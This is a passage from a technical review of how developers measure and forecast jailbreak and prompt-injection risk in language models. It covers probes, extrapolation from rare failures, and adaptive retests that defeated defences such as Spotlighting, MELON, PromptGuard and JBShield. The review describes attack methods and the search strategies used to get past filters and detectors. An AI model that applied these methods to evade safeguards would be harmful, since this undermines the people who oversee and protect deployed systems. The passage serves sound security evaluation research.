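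The contrast may also be exaggerated because the 35-method study measured accuracy, which depends on the threshold, instead of AUROC. A probe that predicted every attack by a new method would succeed would have 50% accuracy on a balanced test, even if it ranked those attacks perfectly. But a badly placed threshold can't explain accuracy below 50%, because a perfect ranking gives at least 50% at any threshold. Some of the results just under 50% could be due to chance, since the test sets in the 2024 version had only 62 to 202 prompts.

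A developer making a hardening claim also can't assume that an outcome-trained probe still works after an update, because the update changes both the model's internal numbers and which attacks succeed. To retrain the probe, the developer has to run attacks on the new version, which already gives the success rates for those attacks. The probe would be most useful for attacks that the developer hasn't run, but the evidence that it works is weakest when those attacks use a new method.

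### A small model that predicts one type of attack

Predictors don't always need access to a model's internals. Zhang, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Distillability of LLM Security Logic*, trained a small language model to predict from the prompt's text alone whether an attack would succeed. They used one type of attack, which can restructure a harmful question in many ways, to make 75 versions of each of 80 questions. They sent each version 20 times to Llama-3-8B, GPT-4o-mini and a Qwen model.

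Success rates varied so much between topics that predicting them directly was only about 60% accurate. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave the small model two versions of the same question and trained it to pick the one that succeeds more often. They trained it on 60 questions and tested it on the other 20. It chose correctly 79% of the time for Llama, 73% for Qwen and 69% for GPT-4o-mini, compared with 50% for guessing. For new versions of the training questions, accuracy was 83% to 84%.

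The experiment excluded all pairs whose success rates differed by less than 20 percentage points, which made the task easier. A developer would also need to know which questions are most likely to get a harmful answer, and how often they would get one. These results don't establish whether the small model could predict either, because it compares only versions of the same question.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't verified whether other types of attack are predictable. Their 20 test questions were new, but the attack was the one the small model had been trained on. The 35-method study suggests that generalizing to new questions is easier than generalizing to new attacks, since its probes also did well until they were tested on a new method. A predictor limited to one known attack can still be useful to an attacker. On one set of questions, trying the versions in the order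 of the small model's ranking reduced the expected number of attempts before the first success against GPT-4o-mini from 11 to fewer than 2.

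## Forecasting rare failures at deployment scale from small tests

Developers test a model on hundreds or thousands of prompts before release, and users may then send it billions. When every attack in the test fails, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the average success rate, but it ignores how close each attack came to working. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) measures this closeness for each test prompt and extrapolates from the closest ones to predict how close the worst prompt would come in a much larger deployment.

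### From near misses to a forecast

The method relies on each prompt's elicitation probability, p. Two prompts may both get a refusal in the test even though one has a p of one in a million and the other one in 10,000. The second prompt is a hundred times closer to working, and if the test contains such prompts, a larger collection probably contains some that are closer still. The forecast takes five steps:

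1. Measure p for every prompt in the test.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. The score rises with p and has no upper limit as p approaches 1.
3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate what share of all prompts would score at least as high as each. In a test of 1,000 prompts, the highest score stands for about one prompt in 1,000 and the tenth highest for about one in 100.
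4. Fit a straight line to these ten points, log(share) = aψ + b.
5. Extend the line. The score that one prompt in n exceeds is ψ = −(log n + b)/a, and the corresponding probability is p = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, p is one in a million for the one-in-100 prompt and one in 10,000 for the one-in-1,000 prompt. A line through these two points gives the following forecast.

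| How rare the prompt is | p | −log p | ψ | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in 100 | 0.0001% | 13.8 | −2.63 | Test |
| One in 1,000 | 0.01% | 9.2 | −2.22 | Test |
| One in 10,000 | 0.2% | 6.1 | −1.81 | Forecast |
| One in 100,000 | 1.7% | 4.1 | −1.41 | Forecast |

Each tenfold step in rarity adds about 0.41 to the score, which means −log p shrinks by a third. The double logarithm matters because p grew a hundredfold between the first two rows, and at that rate it would reach 1% at one in 10,000 and 100% at one in 100,000.

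Developers can also use the line to forecast other risks. An attacker who found the most effective of 100,000 prompts and sent it 100 times would have an 81% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. If users instead sent each of the 100,000 prompts once, the chance of at least one harmful answer would be roughly one in ten, because the small probabilities add up. A developer can start from a success rate and use the line to estimate how many prompts reach it. For a rate of at least 1.7%, the estimate is one prompt in every 100,000.

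Extreme value theory, which CLEVER also used, gives a reason to expect a straight line. For many distributions, the highest value in a large sample follows one of three standard shapes. If that shape is Gumbel, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a score falls in a nearly straight line once the score is high enough. Nothing guarantees that a language model's scores have this shape, or that the top ten of 1,000 prompts are far enough into the tail. Jones and colleagues suggest an analogy with how regularly models improve with more training, but the main evidence for the method is that it worked in their experiments.

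### How accurate the forecasts were

The main experiment covered 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each, a version of Claude without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 prompts meant to draw out information about making or using it. The researchers split these prompts at random into test sets of 100 to 1,000 and simulated deployments of 10,000 to 90,000. They defined p as the probability of one fixed sentence containing a key fact, because they could calculate this directly from a model's word probabilities instead of sampling millions of answers. They forecast the highest p in each deployment for two Claude models and the two base models from which Anthropic developed them.

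The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 (about 250) for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. If the 72% and the 1.7 describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Larger tests reduced the typical error, from about a hundredfold with 100 prompts to about twentyfold with 1,000.

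Forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve. A developer who treated the forecast as an upper bound would still have been wrong about one time in three. Most of the probabilities were very small, so even a large relative error usually meant an absolute error of less than two percentage points.

An experiment closer to real jailbreaking used Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and counted an answer as a success if it contained a keyword for the substance. They made forecasts only where no prompt in a test of 100 worked half the time. Their forecasts of the highest success rate of any prompt in the deployment were off by about 17 percentage points on average. They were right 75% of the time about whether any prompt in the deployment would work more than half the time.

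These errors are large compared with the differences developers would want to detect between two versions of a model. In the test closest to such a comparison, Jones and colleagues used forecasts to choose between two automated attackers, one of which wrote better prompts but cost more. The forecasts picked the attacker that would find the more effective prompt 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the attacker that won more often. Accuracy rose to 79% when the two attackers' results differed by more than a factor of 100. Errors of this size could easily hide a tenfold reduction in the worst p after an update, unless the errors for the two versions largely cancel.

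The simulated attackers didn't adapt to the model, and the test and deployment prompts came from the same distribution because one model generated both sets from one instruction. This makes it the easiest test on the first section's scale of held-out attacks, one that uses new prompts of a known attack. Jones and colleagues acknowledge both limits, noting that real attackers may change their prompts in response to the model and suggesting that developers collect representative prompts from past use or a small beta test.

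They also argue that a forecast for billions of prompts needs only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic scale. But the extra distance is considerable, since going from 1,000 prompts to 100,000 is two tenfold steps and going to a billion is six. Small errors in the top scores also grow at first as the forecast extends further. If the one-in-1,000 prompt in the example had a p of 0.003% instead of 0.01%, the forecast for one in 100,000 would drop from 1.7% to about 0.3%. Fitting ten points instead of two reduces this sensitivity, but all ten come from the same small set of prompts.

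### Measuring probabilities that are too small to sample

The probability of one fixed sentence is a poor substitute for p, the probability of any harmful answer, because a model can word the same instructions in many ways. Sampling answers avoids this problem but requires many samples when p is small. If p is one in 5,000, a tester who samples 500 answers has a 90% chance of seeing nothing harmful.

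In April 2026, Angell and colleagues described a cheaper way to measure p, based on a standard statistical technique called importance sampling. They take the answers from an altered version of the model that misbehaves more often, then correct for the alteration:

1. Collect the model's activations on safe and unsafe examples, and compute the average difference between the two groups.
2. Add a multiple of this difference to the activations while the model writes, which makes harmful answers more likely.
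3. Sample answers from this unsafe version and have a judge label them.
4. Give each harmful answer a weight, its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version, and average over all the answers, with harmless ones counting as zero.

In symbols, with k answers x₁ to x_k,

estimated p = (1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × P_original(xᵢ) / P_unsafe(xᵢ)

where h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose 100 of 500 answers from the unsafe version are harmful, and that on average the original model is 1,000 times less likely to write them. The estimate is 100/500 × 1/1,000, or one in 5,000, and it rests on 100 harmful answers instead of probably none.

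The unsafe version must stay close to the original. If it is altered too much, it produces harmful answers that the original would almost never write, and a few answers with large weights then determine the estimate. Angell and colleagues therefore blend the two models' word probabilities, or let the original take over after the first few words, and search for the settings that give the most stable estimates.

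On the 313 plain harmful requests described earlier, 1,000 of these samples generally gave about the same estimate as 10,000 ordinary ones. The researchers report that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall and can estimate a p near one in 10,000 from 500 samples. But 10,000 ordinary samples can't confirm much smaller values, and the comparison left out requests for which the ordinary samples included no harmful answer. The estimate of one in eight million for the question about xenophobic attitudes is therefore an extrapolation that hasn't been checked directly. If the unsafe version rarely produces the kind of harmful answer that the original would give, the estimate will usually be too low.

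The method needs access to the model's weights, so a developer can use it but most outside testers can't. The result also depends on the judge, as any attack success rate does.

Angell and colleagues used the estimates to forecast the worst case among unseen queries. They put a random 30% of their rewritten requests in the test and the other 70% in the deployment. The predicted chance that the worst query would exceed a given p closely matched the actual chance. This forecast was easy because the deployment was only 2.3 times the size of the test and, with 25 rewrites of each request, nearly every request in the deployment had also appeared in the test in other words.

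### Success after many tries at the same request

An attacker who wants one particular answer can keep trying different versions of the same request. Attempts succeed more often on some requests than on others, so a forecast can't simply put the average success rate into the formula for repeated attempts. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models these differences with a method called SABER.

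They assume that the chance of success per try varies across requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Averaging the repeated-attempt formula over this curve gives the share of requests that attackers break within N tries. For large N it is approximately

share broken = 1 − C × N^(−α), where C = Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)

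and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The share of requests that are still unbroken therefore shrinks as a power of N. The parameter α describes how many requests are very hard to break. If it is small, there are many of them, and extra tries help the attacker slowly. The paper's discussion at one point gives this relationship the wrong way round, but its formulas are clear.

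To make a forecast, the tester tries each request n times, estimates α and β from the numbers of successes, and scales up from the share already broken:

share unbroken after N tries = share unbroken after n tries × (n/N)^α

If α is 0.4, 40% of the requests still unbroken after a given number of tries will remain unbroken after ten times as many. So if 30% of requests are unbroken after 100 tries, 12% should be unbroken after 1,000.

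The simple alternative estimates each request's chance of success from its own results alone and puts that estimate into the repeated-attempt formula. A request that failed all 100 tries gets an estimated chance of zero, so the formula predicts it will never work. If chances across requests follow a Beta distribution with α = 0.4 and β = 4, the same request has about a 60% chance of working at least once in the next 900 tries.

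Feng and colleagues tested both methods on 159 requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark, using three automated attackers, two target models and two judges. They used 100 tries per request to predict the share of requests that would be broken after 1,000 tries. For GPT-4.1-mini with one of the judges, the average error was 1.66 percentage points for SABER and 12.04 for the simple formula.

| Attacker | Actual share broken | Simple formula | SABER |
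|---|---|---|---|
| A trained model adds text to the request | 75.2% | 63.4% | 74.3% |
| Random changes to letters and capitals | 92.6% | 77.2% | 89.4% |
| A trained model rewrites the request | 100.0% | 97.5% | 99.7% |

The improvement is large, but SABER still tended to underestimate the attacker. Nine of its twelve predictions were too low, and in the worst case it predicted 82.5% when the actual share was 88.6%. Errors in percentage points also look small because nearly every request had been broken by 1,000 tries. In one case SABER predicted that 3.6% of requests would remain unbroken, but only 1.3% did.

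SABER can also be used to estimate how many tries an attack needs, which helps in checking a claim that hardening has made attacks take more effort. Feng and colleagues used 200 tries per request to predict how many tries each of three attacks would need to break 95% of the requests. They predicted 466, 382 and 197, and the actual numbers were 484, 320 and 223. Comparing attacks on a single try can't give these estimates and may rank the attacks in the wrong order. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random letter changes worked less often than the added text on a single try, but broke more requests when attackers had 15 tries.

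Feng and colleagues stress that the fitted parameters apply only to one combination of attacker, model, judge and set of requests. A developer would have to estimate them again after an update. SABER also treats attempts as independent, so an attacker who learns from failed ones could succeed sooner than it predicts.

### When the test lacks a rare kind of prompt

More tries and more precise probabilities don't help if the most dangerous prompts are of a kind that the test doesn't contain. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, analyse how this affects the straight-line forecast. They write its error as

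forecast score − actual highest score = noise + curvature − missing kind + remainder

The noise comes from which prompts the test happens to include. When the line is fitted to ten scores, noise makes the forecast too high on average, which may explain why only 34% of the forecasts by Jones and colleagues were too low. The curvature term is there because the true tail may bend. The forecast is too high if scores rise more slowly than the line as prompts get rarer, and too low if they rise faster. The missing-kind term always lowers the forecast. The remainder is small for some distributions but can be as large as the noise for others.

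Suppose that, in the earlier example, one prompt in 20,000 uses a trick that works half the time. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 95% chance of containing none of them, and a deployment of 100,000 has a 99% chance of containing at least one. The forecast for the worst prompt is still 1.7%, but the true figure is 50%. This can happen even if the test prompts are an unbiased sample. If the model's scores on common prompts carry little information about the trick, no other way of extrapolating from those prompts would find it.

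Schwarzer and Niekum also prove that the test and deployment distributions can be almost identical by standard overall measures and still differ by any amount in their rarest cases, given a large enough deployment. A developer who checks that the test prompts resemble real traffic overall therefore hasn't checked the rare cases that determine the worst case.

An experiment tested the forecast on 85,601 English prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and ChatGPT. It measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word, for eleven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families with 270 million to 32 billion parameters. Forecasts based on 44 prompts were too low for every model at some deployment sizes. At the size where each model's forecast was furthest below the actual highest probability, the actual value was 5 to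 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast.

These factors are worst cases, because Schwarzer and Niekum chose the least favourable deployment size for each model, and 44 prompts is a smaller test than any that Jones and colleagues used. An offensive first word is also a much milder failure than a jailbreak. For the smallest Qwen3 model and a similar score, forecasts for a deployment ten times the size of the test were too low on average with 1,000 test prompts, slightly too high with 5,000, and clearly too high with 25,000. A forecast that errs on the safe side at one test size may therefore not do so at another.

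### Training a model so that its failures are easier to forecast

Ordinary safety training doesn't necessarily make the forecast more reliable, because it may lower the risk of every prompt but leave the worst ones just as far above the fitted line. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose training the model so that the forecast fits it better. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts at random into a small test and a large simulated deployment, fit the line to the test, and measure its errors on the highest scores in the deployment. They then adjust the model's weights to reduce the sum of the squared errors.

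Training can make a model more predictable by making it worse. In an early version of the experiment, training reduced the squared forecast error from 2.9 to 0.33 but raised the highest chance of a harmful output from about 11% to more than 50%. The main version prevents this by using only corrections that would lower a prompt's risk.

The main experiment with a language model was a password game like the one in the first section. The researchers trained a small Qwen3 model on prompts for 33 passwords and tested the forecasts on seven others. About 0.3% of the prompts contained text that an automated search had optimised to extract the password, so a test of 44 prompts usually had none and a deployment of 891 usually had some. This training cut the squared forecast error on the new passwords by a factor of about 60. Forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 57 before training and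 less than two afterwards. Training the model directly not to leak reduced the squared error by less than a factor of six, as did correcting the forecast afterwards without changing the model.

The highest chance of a leak also fell by about 40 orders of magnitude, roughly as much as with direct training. At that level, it doesn't matter in practice whether the forecast for these prompts is off by a factor of 2 or 50. The remaining danger comes from other kinds of prompts.

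The score covers only the first word of a reply, so the model could have learned to leak the password later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this with a larger model and a stricter system prompt. The original model leaked the password in 388 of 8,064 longer replies, and 170 of those leaks came after the first word. Neither the trained model nor the directly trained model ever leaked it.

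On the WildChat prompts, the same training at first improved the forecasts a great deal, but the models the researchers checked no longer gave usable replies and produced mostly asterisks. The training penalised changes to the model's behaviour on ordinary prompts, but it applied the penalty at the marker that opens the model's private reasoning instead of at the beginning of the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum don't count these runs as evidence for their method. The same problem affects their claim that, in the password game, their training changed the model over a hundred times less than direct training did. They measured the change at that opening marker, and at the beginning of the reply the difference was only about twofold.

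A gentler version of the training applies the penalty in the right place and is designed to keep each prompt's risk close to its original level. On WildChat it reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 3.2, enough to turn a 30-fold miss into about a sevenfold one. Forecasts improved for 33 of 40 held-out sets of prompts, and the models answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally. This result is more modest, but it is better evidence that training can straighten the tail without disrupting the model's ordinary behavior.

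Whether this repairs the evidence for a vulnerability prediction depends on which attacks the prediction covers. The improvement holds for new passwords and new prompts of familiar kinds. It also carried over to five other ways of fitting the tail that the training had never used. A developer who needs many such forecasts, each from a small test, could benefit.

Training improves the forecast only for kinds of attack the developer already knows about. It reduces the error from kinds of prompt missing from the test set by lowering the model's risk on those rare prompts, which requires examples of them. In their experiment on shifted distributions, Schwarzer and Niekum took all the test prompts from the mildest of five families and all the deployment prompts from the other four, which raised the original model's squared error from about 3 to 14. Training reduced the error under this shift by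 a factor of 59, but the training data contained prompts from all five families, split in the same way, so, as they acknowledge, the experiment doesn't test an unforeseen shift. The optimised prompts also came from a search against the original model, and an attacker could run the same search against the trained one.

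## Defences retested by attackers who know how they work

Most of the experiments described so far used attackers who don't react to the defence. Other researchers pick a published defence, study how it works and then try to break it. They started doing this with image classifiers before language models, and most of the defences they attacked in both fields have failed.

### Two rounds of retests on image classifiers

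Athalye, Carlini and Wagner retested nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). All nine papers claimed that small changes to an image would rarely fool the classifier, even if the attacker had full access to it, but none offered a mathematical proof. Athalye and colleagues broke six defences completely and one partly, staying within the limits each paper had set for the attacker.

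All seven defences relied on gradient masking, the problem Goodfellow raised about CLEVER, so attacks that follow the slope of the classifier's output had failed in the original tests. One defence randomly resized and padded each image. Its inventors' best attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to 32.8%. They dismissed a stronger attack, which would have covered many more of the random choices, as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues ran an attack of this kind and reduced accuracy to zero.

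Another paper reported 80% accuracy against an attacker with full access, but only 67% against images made to fool a different model. This was a sign that its test had failed, because an attacker with full access can do everything a less informed one can, and so should have brought accuracy down to 67% or lower. Athalye and colleagues brought it down to 30%.

The only two defences that performed nearly as well in the retest as their inventors had claimed both used adversarial training, in which the classifier learns from attacked images. They classified only 47% and 15% of attacked images correctly. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still lists adversarial training as one of the few defences that withstand adaptive attacks, though it scales poorly to larger models and doesn't protect against other kinds of alteration.

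Researchers responded by testing their own defences more thoroughly. The share who used adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020, according to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020). Tramèr and colleagues also retested 13 recent defences and got past every one, although not always completely.

Many of the original tests were described as adaptive but weren't properly tailored to the defence. Researchers often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without changing it to suit their own. Others optimised the wrong objective, so even a perfect search could have missed images that fooled the classifier. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original papers. But no single attack would have worked on all 13 defences,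 and they concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated.

### Twelve language-model defences

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues published *The Attacker Moves Second*, which retested 12 defences for language models. They argued that testing had become worse than it was for image classifiers a decade earlier, because most researchers now used fixed lists of old attacks or ran a standard attack without adapting it. The 12 defences fall into four groups:

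- Three change the prompt. Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds wording optimised to prevent jailbreaks.
- Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta SecAlign train the model on examples of attacks.
- Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are filters that look for attacks.
- Data Sentinel and MELON run a hidden check. MELON, for example, runs the model a second time without the user's request. If the model takes the same actions anyway, the instructions probably came from the untrusted text.

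The researchers used four kinds of search: following gradients, training an attacking model by reinforcement learning, having a language model repeatedly improve its best attempts, and using human attackers. All four repeat a cycle of proposing attacks, scoring them and revising the best ones. For each defence, the researchers chose the methods they expected to work best, so most defences faced only one or two of the four. The attacking model trained by reinforcement learning also received the section of each paper that explained the defence.

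Eight of the defences were tested on 80 tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent works with e-mail, files and other tools while an attacker plants instructions in the material it reads. The table gives attack success rates first for the benchmark's fixed attack and then for the language-model search, which had up to 800 queries per task. The eighth defence, Meta SecAlign, has its own column because it is itself a model.

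| Added defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Meta SecAlign | GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% → 100% | 5% → 96% | 0% → 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% → 99% | 1% → 99% | 0% → 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% → 95% | 4% → 99% | 0% → 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% → 90% | 6% → 94% | 0% → 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% → 94% | 4% → 95% | 0% → 75% |
| PIGuard | 0% → 71% | 0% → 64% | 0% → 49% |
| Model Armor | 28% → 90% | 4% → 82% | 0% → 56% |
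| MELON | 0% → 89% | 0% → 84% | 0% → 71% |

Nasr and colleagues say that attack success against the two prompt-based defences in the table, Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, rose from as low as 1% with the fixed attack to more than 95% with the search. The 1% is for Spotlighting on Meta SecAlign, where the fixed attack succeeded only 5% of the time without Spotlighting. On Gemini, Spotlighting made almost no difference to the success rate of either attack. GPT-5 Mini resisted the fixed attack completely with or without a defence, so a 0% result on that model would not have shown whether any of these defences worked.

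The search was less successful against GPT-5 Mini. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would make it more successful, but they didn't test this. They also conclude that the prompt-based defences make a model no more robust. The GPT-5 Mini results don't fit that conclusion, because Spotlighting lowered the rate from 75% to 47%. If the 80 outcomes are independent, the 28-point gap is nearly four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance.

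The other four defences did no better. Attacks using reinforcement learning succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and in every case tried against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. Against Data Sentinel, the attacker made the model do a different task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence. The researchers checked all successful attacks by hand, because an automated search can learn to exploit the scoring. In one early run against StruQ, the attacker got high scores just by repeating a phrase until the model was likely to echo it.

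More than 500 people took part in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes and 40 challenges. Participants could watch the agent's actions after each attempt and try again. At least one person succeeded on each of the 29 combinations of task, model and defence that the search also attempted, while the search succeeded on 69% of them. The comparison favours people, because many of them attempted each combination and the search ran only once. But the best of the participants who attempted all 29 did slightly better than the search, with 75%.

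Knowing how the defence worked helped, but often wasn't necessary. With Llama 3.3 70B, the search got past MELON 76% of the time without details of how MELON worked and 95% of the time with them.

### Eight prompt-injection defences

Seven months earlier, in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) retested eight defences on two small agents, built on Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B. They used 100 test cases and gave the attacker full access to the model and the defence. An attack counted as successful if the agent carried out the planted instruction, for example by sending a user's medical data to the attacker.

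Without a defence, ordinary attacks succeeded 56% of the time on the Vicuna agent and 9% on the Llama agent. Most of the defences lowered the Vicuna figure, in one case to 12%. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time against each of the eight defences on the Vicuna agent and each of the six tested on the Llama agent. A detector from Protect AI flagged 61% of the ordinary attacks, but only 1% of the adaptive ones on the Vicuna agent and 10% on the Llama agent.

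The 9% success rate on the Llama agent comes from a weaker attack than the rate of over 50%, so the rise doesn't show that the defences made the agent more vulnerable. Zhan and colleagues don't report how often adaptive attacks succeed when there is no defence. If that rate were 100%, a defence that brought it down to 55% would have stopped nearly half of the attacks. Their results establish that an attacker can get past all eight defences, but not how much protection each one provides. Nasr and colleagues' table is better evidence of that protection because its first row gives results for the same search against models with no added defence.

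### How JBShield failed and its replacement was tested

*Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, May 2026) retested the jailbreak detector JBShield and then built a new one. JBShield looks for two signals in a model's activations, one for harmful content and one for jailbreaking, and flags a prompt only if both are strong enough. Its inventors had reported that attacks adapted to weaken the first signal and strengthen the second had a 0% success rate on Llama-3-8B.

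Derya and Sunar got past JBShield with an attack that they developed in stages. The first version only tried to stop the model from refusing, and at most 6.1% of the prompts it produced both got a harmful answer and avoided detection. A developer who ran only this version could have reported that JBShield had survived an adaptive attack. The final version also suppressed the harmful-content signal, which was enough to avoid detection because JBShield flags a prompt only when it detects both that signal and a second one. It succeeded 46.2% of the time on average over five configurations and 53.4% of the time in the best one. These percentages exclude requests for which the search never produced a candidate. Counting those, the best configuration succeeded on 47 of 100 requests. When JBShield also steered the model toward a safe answer, the best rate was 30.7%.

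Their replacement, RTV, takes 15 measurements from three layers of the model. It flags any prompt whose measurements resemble neither those of ordinary harmless requests nor those of ordinary harmful ones. At a threshold meant to flag 5% of ordinary prompts, RTV caught all 164 prompts designed to beat JBShield. This is weak evidence of its robustness, since nobody had designed those prompts to beat RTV.

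Derya and Sunar therefore attacked RTV too, with full knowledge of its measurements and threshold. The better of two new attacks succeeded on 7 of 100 requests (95% interval about 3% to 14%). It used an average of 514.5 search steps per request, 13 times as many as the attack on JBShield. Derya and Sunar attribute RTV's resistance to a conflict between the attacker's goals. To get an answer, the attack has to move the measurements away from the model's refusal pattern, which also makes them look less like those of a harmless request.

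This is a much better test than JBShield originally had, but several questions remain open:

- Derya and Sunar stopped each attack after 600 steps. Most attempts used nearly all of them, so a longer search might succeed more often.
- The attacker could only add a string of text to the request. On 50 fluently worded jailbreaks from PAIR, an older automated attack that didn't target RTV at all, RTV missed 42%. Derya and Sunar report only detection for these prompts, not how many got a harmful answer.
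- All the experiments used one model with eight billion parameters, and RTV's designers were the only people who attacked it.

### What base rate these retests support

These are the results of the five retests.

| Retest | Defences tested | Broken | How the researchers chose them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athalye and colleagues, 2018 | 9 | 7, one only partly | All the unproven defences at one conference that claimed to resist full access |
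| Tramèr and colleagues, 2020 | 13 | 13 | Accepted at a leading conference, one per idea |
| Zhan and colleagues, 2025 | 8 | 8 | A representative set for prompt injection |
| Nasr and colleagues, 2025 | 12 | 12 | A wide range of techniques |
| Derya and Sunar, 2026 | 1 | 1 | A detector with a reported success rate of 0% |

The three retests of language-model defences cover about 19 different defences, after removing duplicates (Protect AI's detector and prompt sandwiching each appear in two retests). All of them failed. If they were a random sample, the exact version of the rule of three would give a 95% upper bound of about 15% on the share of defences that are sound. Even under this favourable assumption, the range is wide. By Bayes' rule, a defence that passes the hypothetical metric described earlier would have a 30% chance of being sound if 5% of defences are sound, and nearly 60% if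 15% are.

The 19 are not a random sample, though. Nasr and colleagues left out defences such as CaMeL, which have the agent plan its actions before it reads any untrusted text, because their attack was guaranteed to fail on most of the tasks. These defences limit what an agent can do, so they aren't a general solution, but leaving them out makes the failure rate higher than it would be for all published defences. Athalye and colleagues also excluded two defences with proofs and one that claimed only to resist attackers without full access. Counting all three as successes would lower the failure rate for that conference from 7 in 9 to 7 in 12, or 58%.

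Readers also mostly hear about attacks that worked, because a team that spends two months failing to break a defence has little to publish. Tramèr and colleagues rule out this bias within their own study by stating that they report on every defence they initially selected. A paper about one defence, such as the JBShield retest, is much more exposed to it, because the paper might not have appeared if the attack had failed.

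It is also unclear whether the rate applies to commercial products. Most of the language-model defences were research prototypes or open-source tools, tested one at a time, whereas a company can combine several filters with a trained model, suspend suspicious accounts and repair weaknesses as attackers find them. Nasr and colleagues write that their attacks also worked when they combined several guardrails, and Model Armor, a commercial product, failed too. However, in a small test in Munirathinam (2026), *Beyond Pattern Matching*, inputs rewritten to evade one detector reduced its detection rate from 100% to 0%, but a full stack of detectors still caught all 20 of them. Munirathinam designed both the defence and the attack, and the attack targeted only one layer, so the test doesn't show how well the stack would resist someone trying to evade all of it.

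The evidence therefore supports a high failure rate, probably well above half, when skilled attackers know how a defence works and that defence relies on a single prompt, filter or round of training. It doesn't support a precise figure, and it is much weaker evidence about systems that restrict what an agent can do, or about how long a layered commercial system will withstand attack.

### Whether raising the attacker's cost counts as protection

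Researchers disagree about what it means for a defence to be broken. Athalye and colleagues argue that it is "not meaningful" to limit an attacker's computing power artificially. If finding a successful attack takes one second on one defence and ten on another, they consider the two equally robust. Nasr and colleagues likewise hold that a defence isn't robust if any adaptive version of their search gets past it. They accept the amount of computation an attack needs as protection when it is beyond current technology, as in cryptography, but not when a cluster of processors can complete it in a day.

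On this view, one successful attack within the threat model refutes a claim of robustness, however many attempts it took. A proof can support such a claim, and so can a serious but failed attempt to break the defence, though more weakly.

Others count the attacker's effort as part of the result. Derya and Sunar present both the 7% success rate and the 13-fold increase in search steps as evidence that RTV works. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) examines whether image defences that fail against attackers with full access might still help against weaker ones. It measures how nine defences perform as an adaptive attacker without access to the model's internals gets stronger. On this view, a defence should be judged by how the attack success rate rises with queries, time or money, compared with an undefended system. Even Nasr and colleagues say that filters are useful for stopping unsophisticated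 attackers.

Their experiments give some evidence of how much effort an attack takes, although they weren't designed to measure it. On Gemini, the search needed a median of 13 queries to find its first successful attack when there was no defence, 14 with Spotlighting, 30 with Protect AI and 46 with PIGuard. These medians leave out tasks on which the search never succeeded, so they understate the number of queries needed against PIGuard, where that happened on 29% of the tasks. But PIGuard also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 74% to 39%.

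In the human competition, MELON cut the share of successful submissions on one Gemini model from 11.1% to 0.4%. At these rates, an attacker would need about 250 submissions per success instead of nine. But the competition's rates are a poor measure of the effort an attack takes, because participants' skill and persistence varied widely. On four of six models, participants succeeded more often with Spotlighting than without it, though Spotlighting probably doesn't help attackers.

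Raising the number of queries an attack needs from 13 to 46 makes little difference to someone who can run a program overnight against a private copy of the system, but it can matter a great deal to someone who has to use the provider's own service and loses an account after a few suspicious messages. A developer who claims to have made attacks harder therefore has to specify the threat model, including which attackers the claim covers. The added effort also has to apply to every attack. If one attacker can find a prompt that works everywhere and post it online, others can reuse it with almost no effort.

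The measured effort needed to break a defence also depends on the best attack known at the time. Derya and Sunar's first attack on JBShield had failed, which made the defence look much harder to break than it was. Their final attack needed only about 40 steps on average. The 13-fold figure for RTV is limited by the 600-step cap, which kept the ratio from exceeding about 15 however hard RTV was to break. The number of steps per success would be more informative. Dividing the average number of steps by the success rate gives roughly 74 for JBShield and 7,350 for RTV, a hundredfold difference, although a better attack could shrink it.

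*Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) calls it "nontrivial" to tell whether an image classifier is really robust or attacks on it are just harder to find. A developer who sees attacks' success rate drop after an update faces the same difficulty.

### What makes an adaptive test credible

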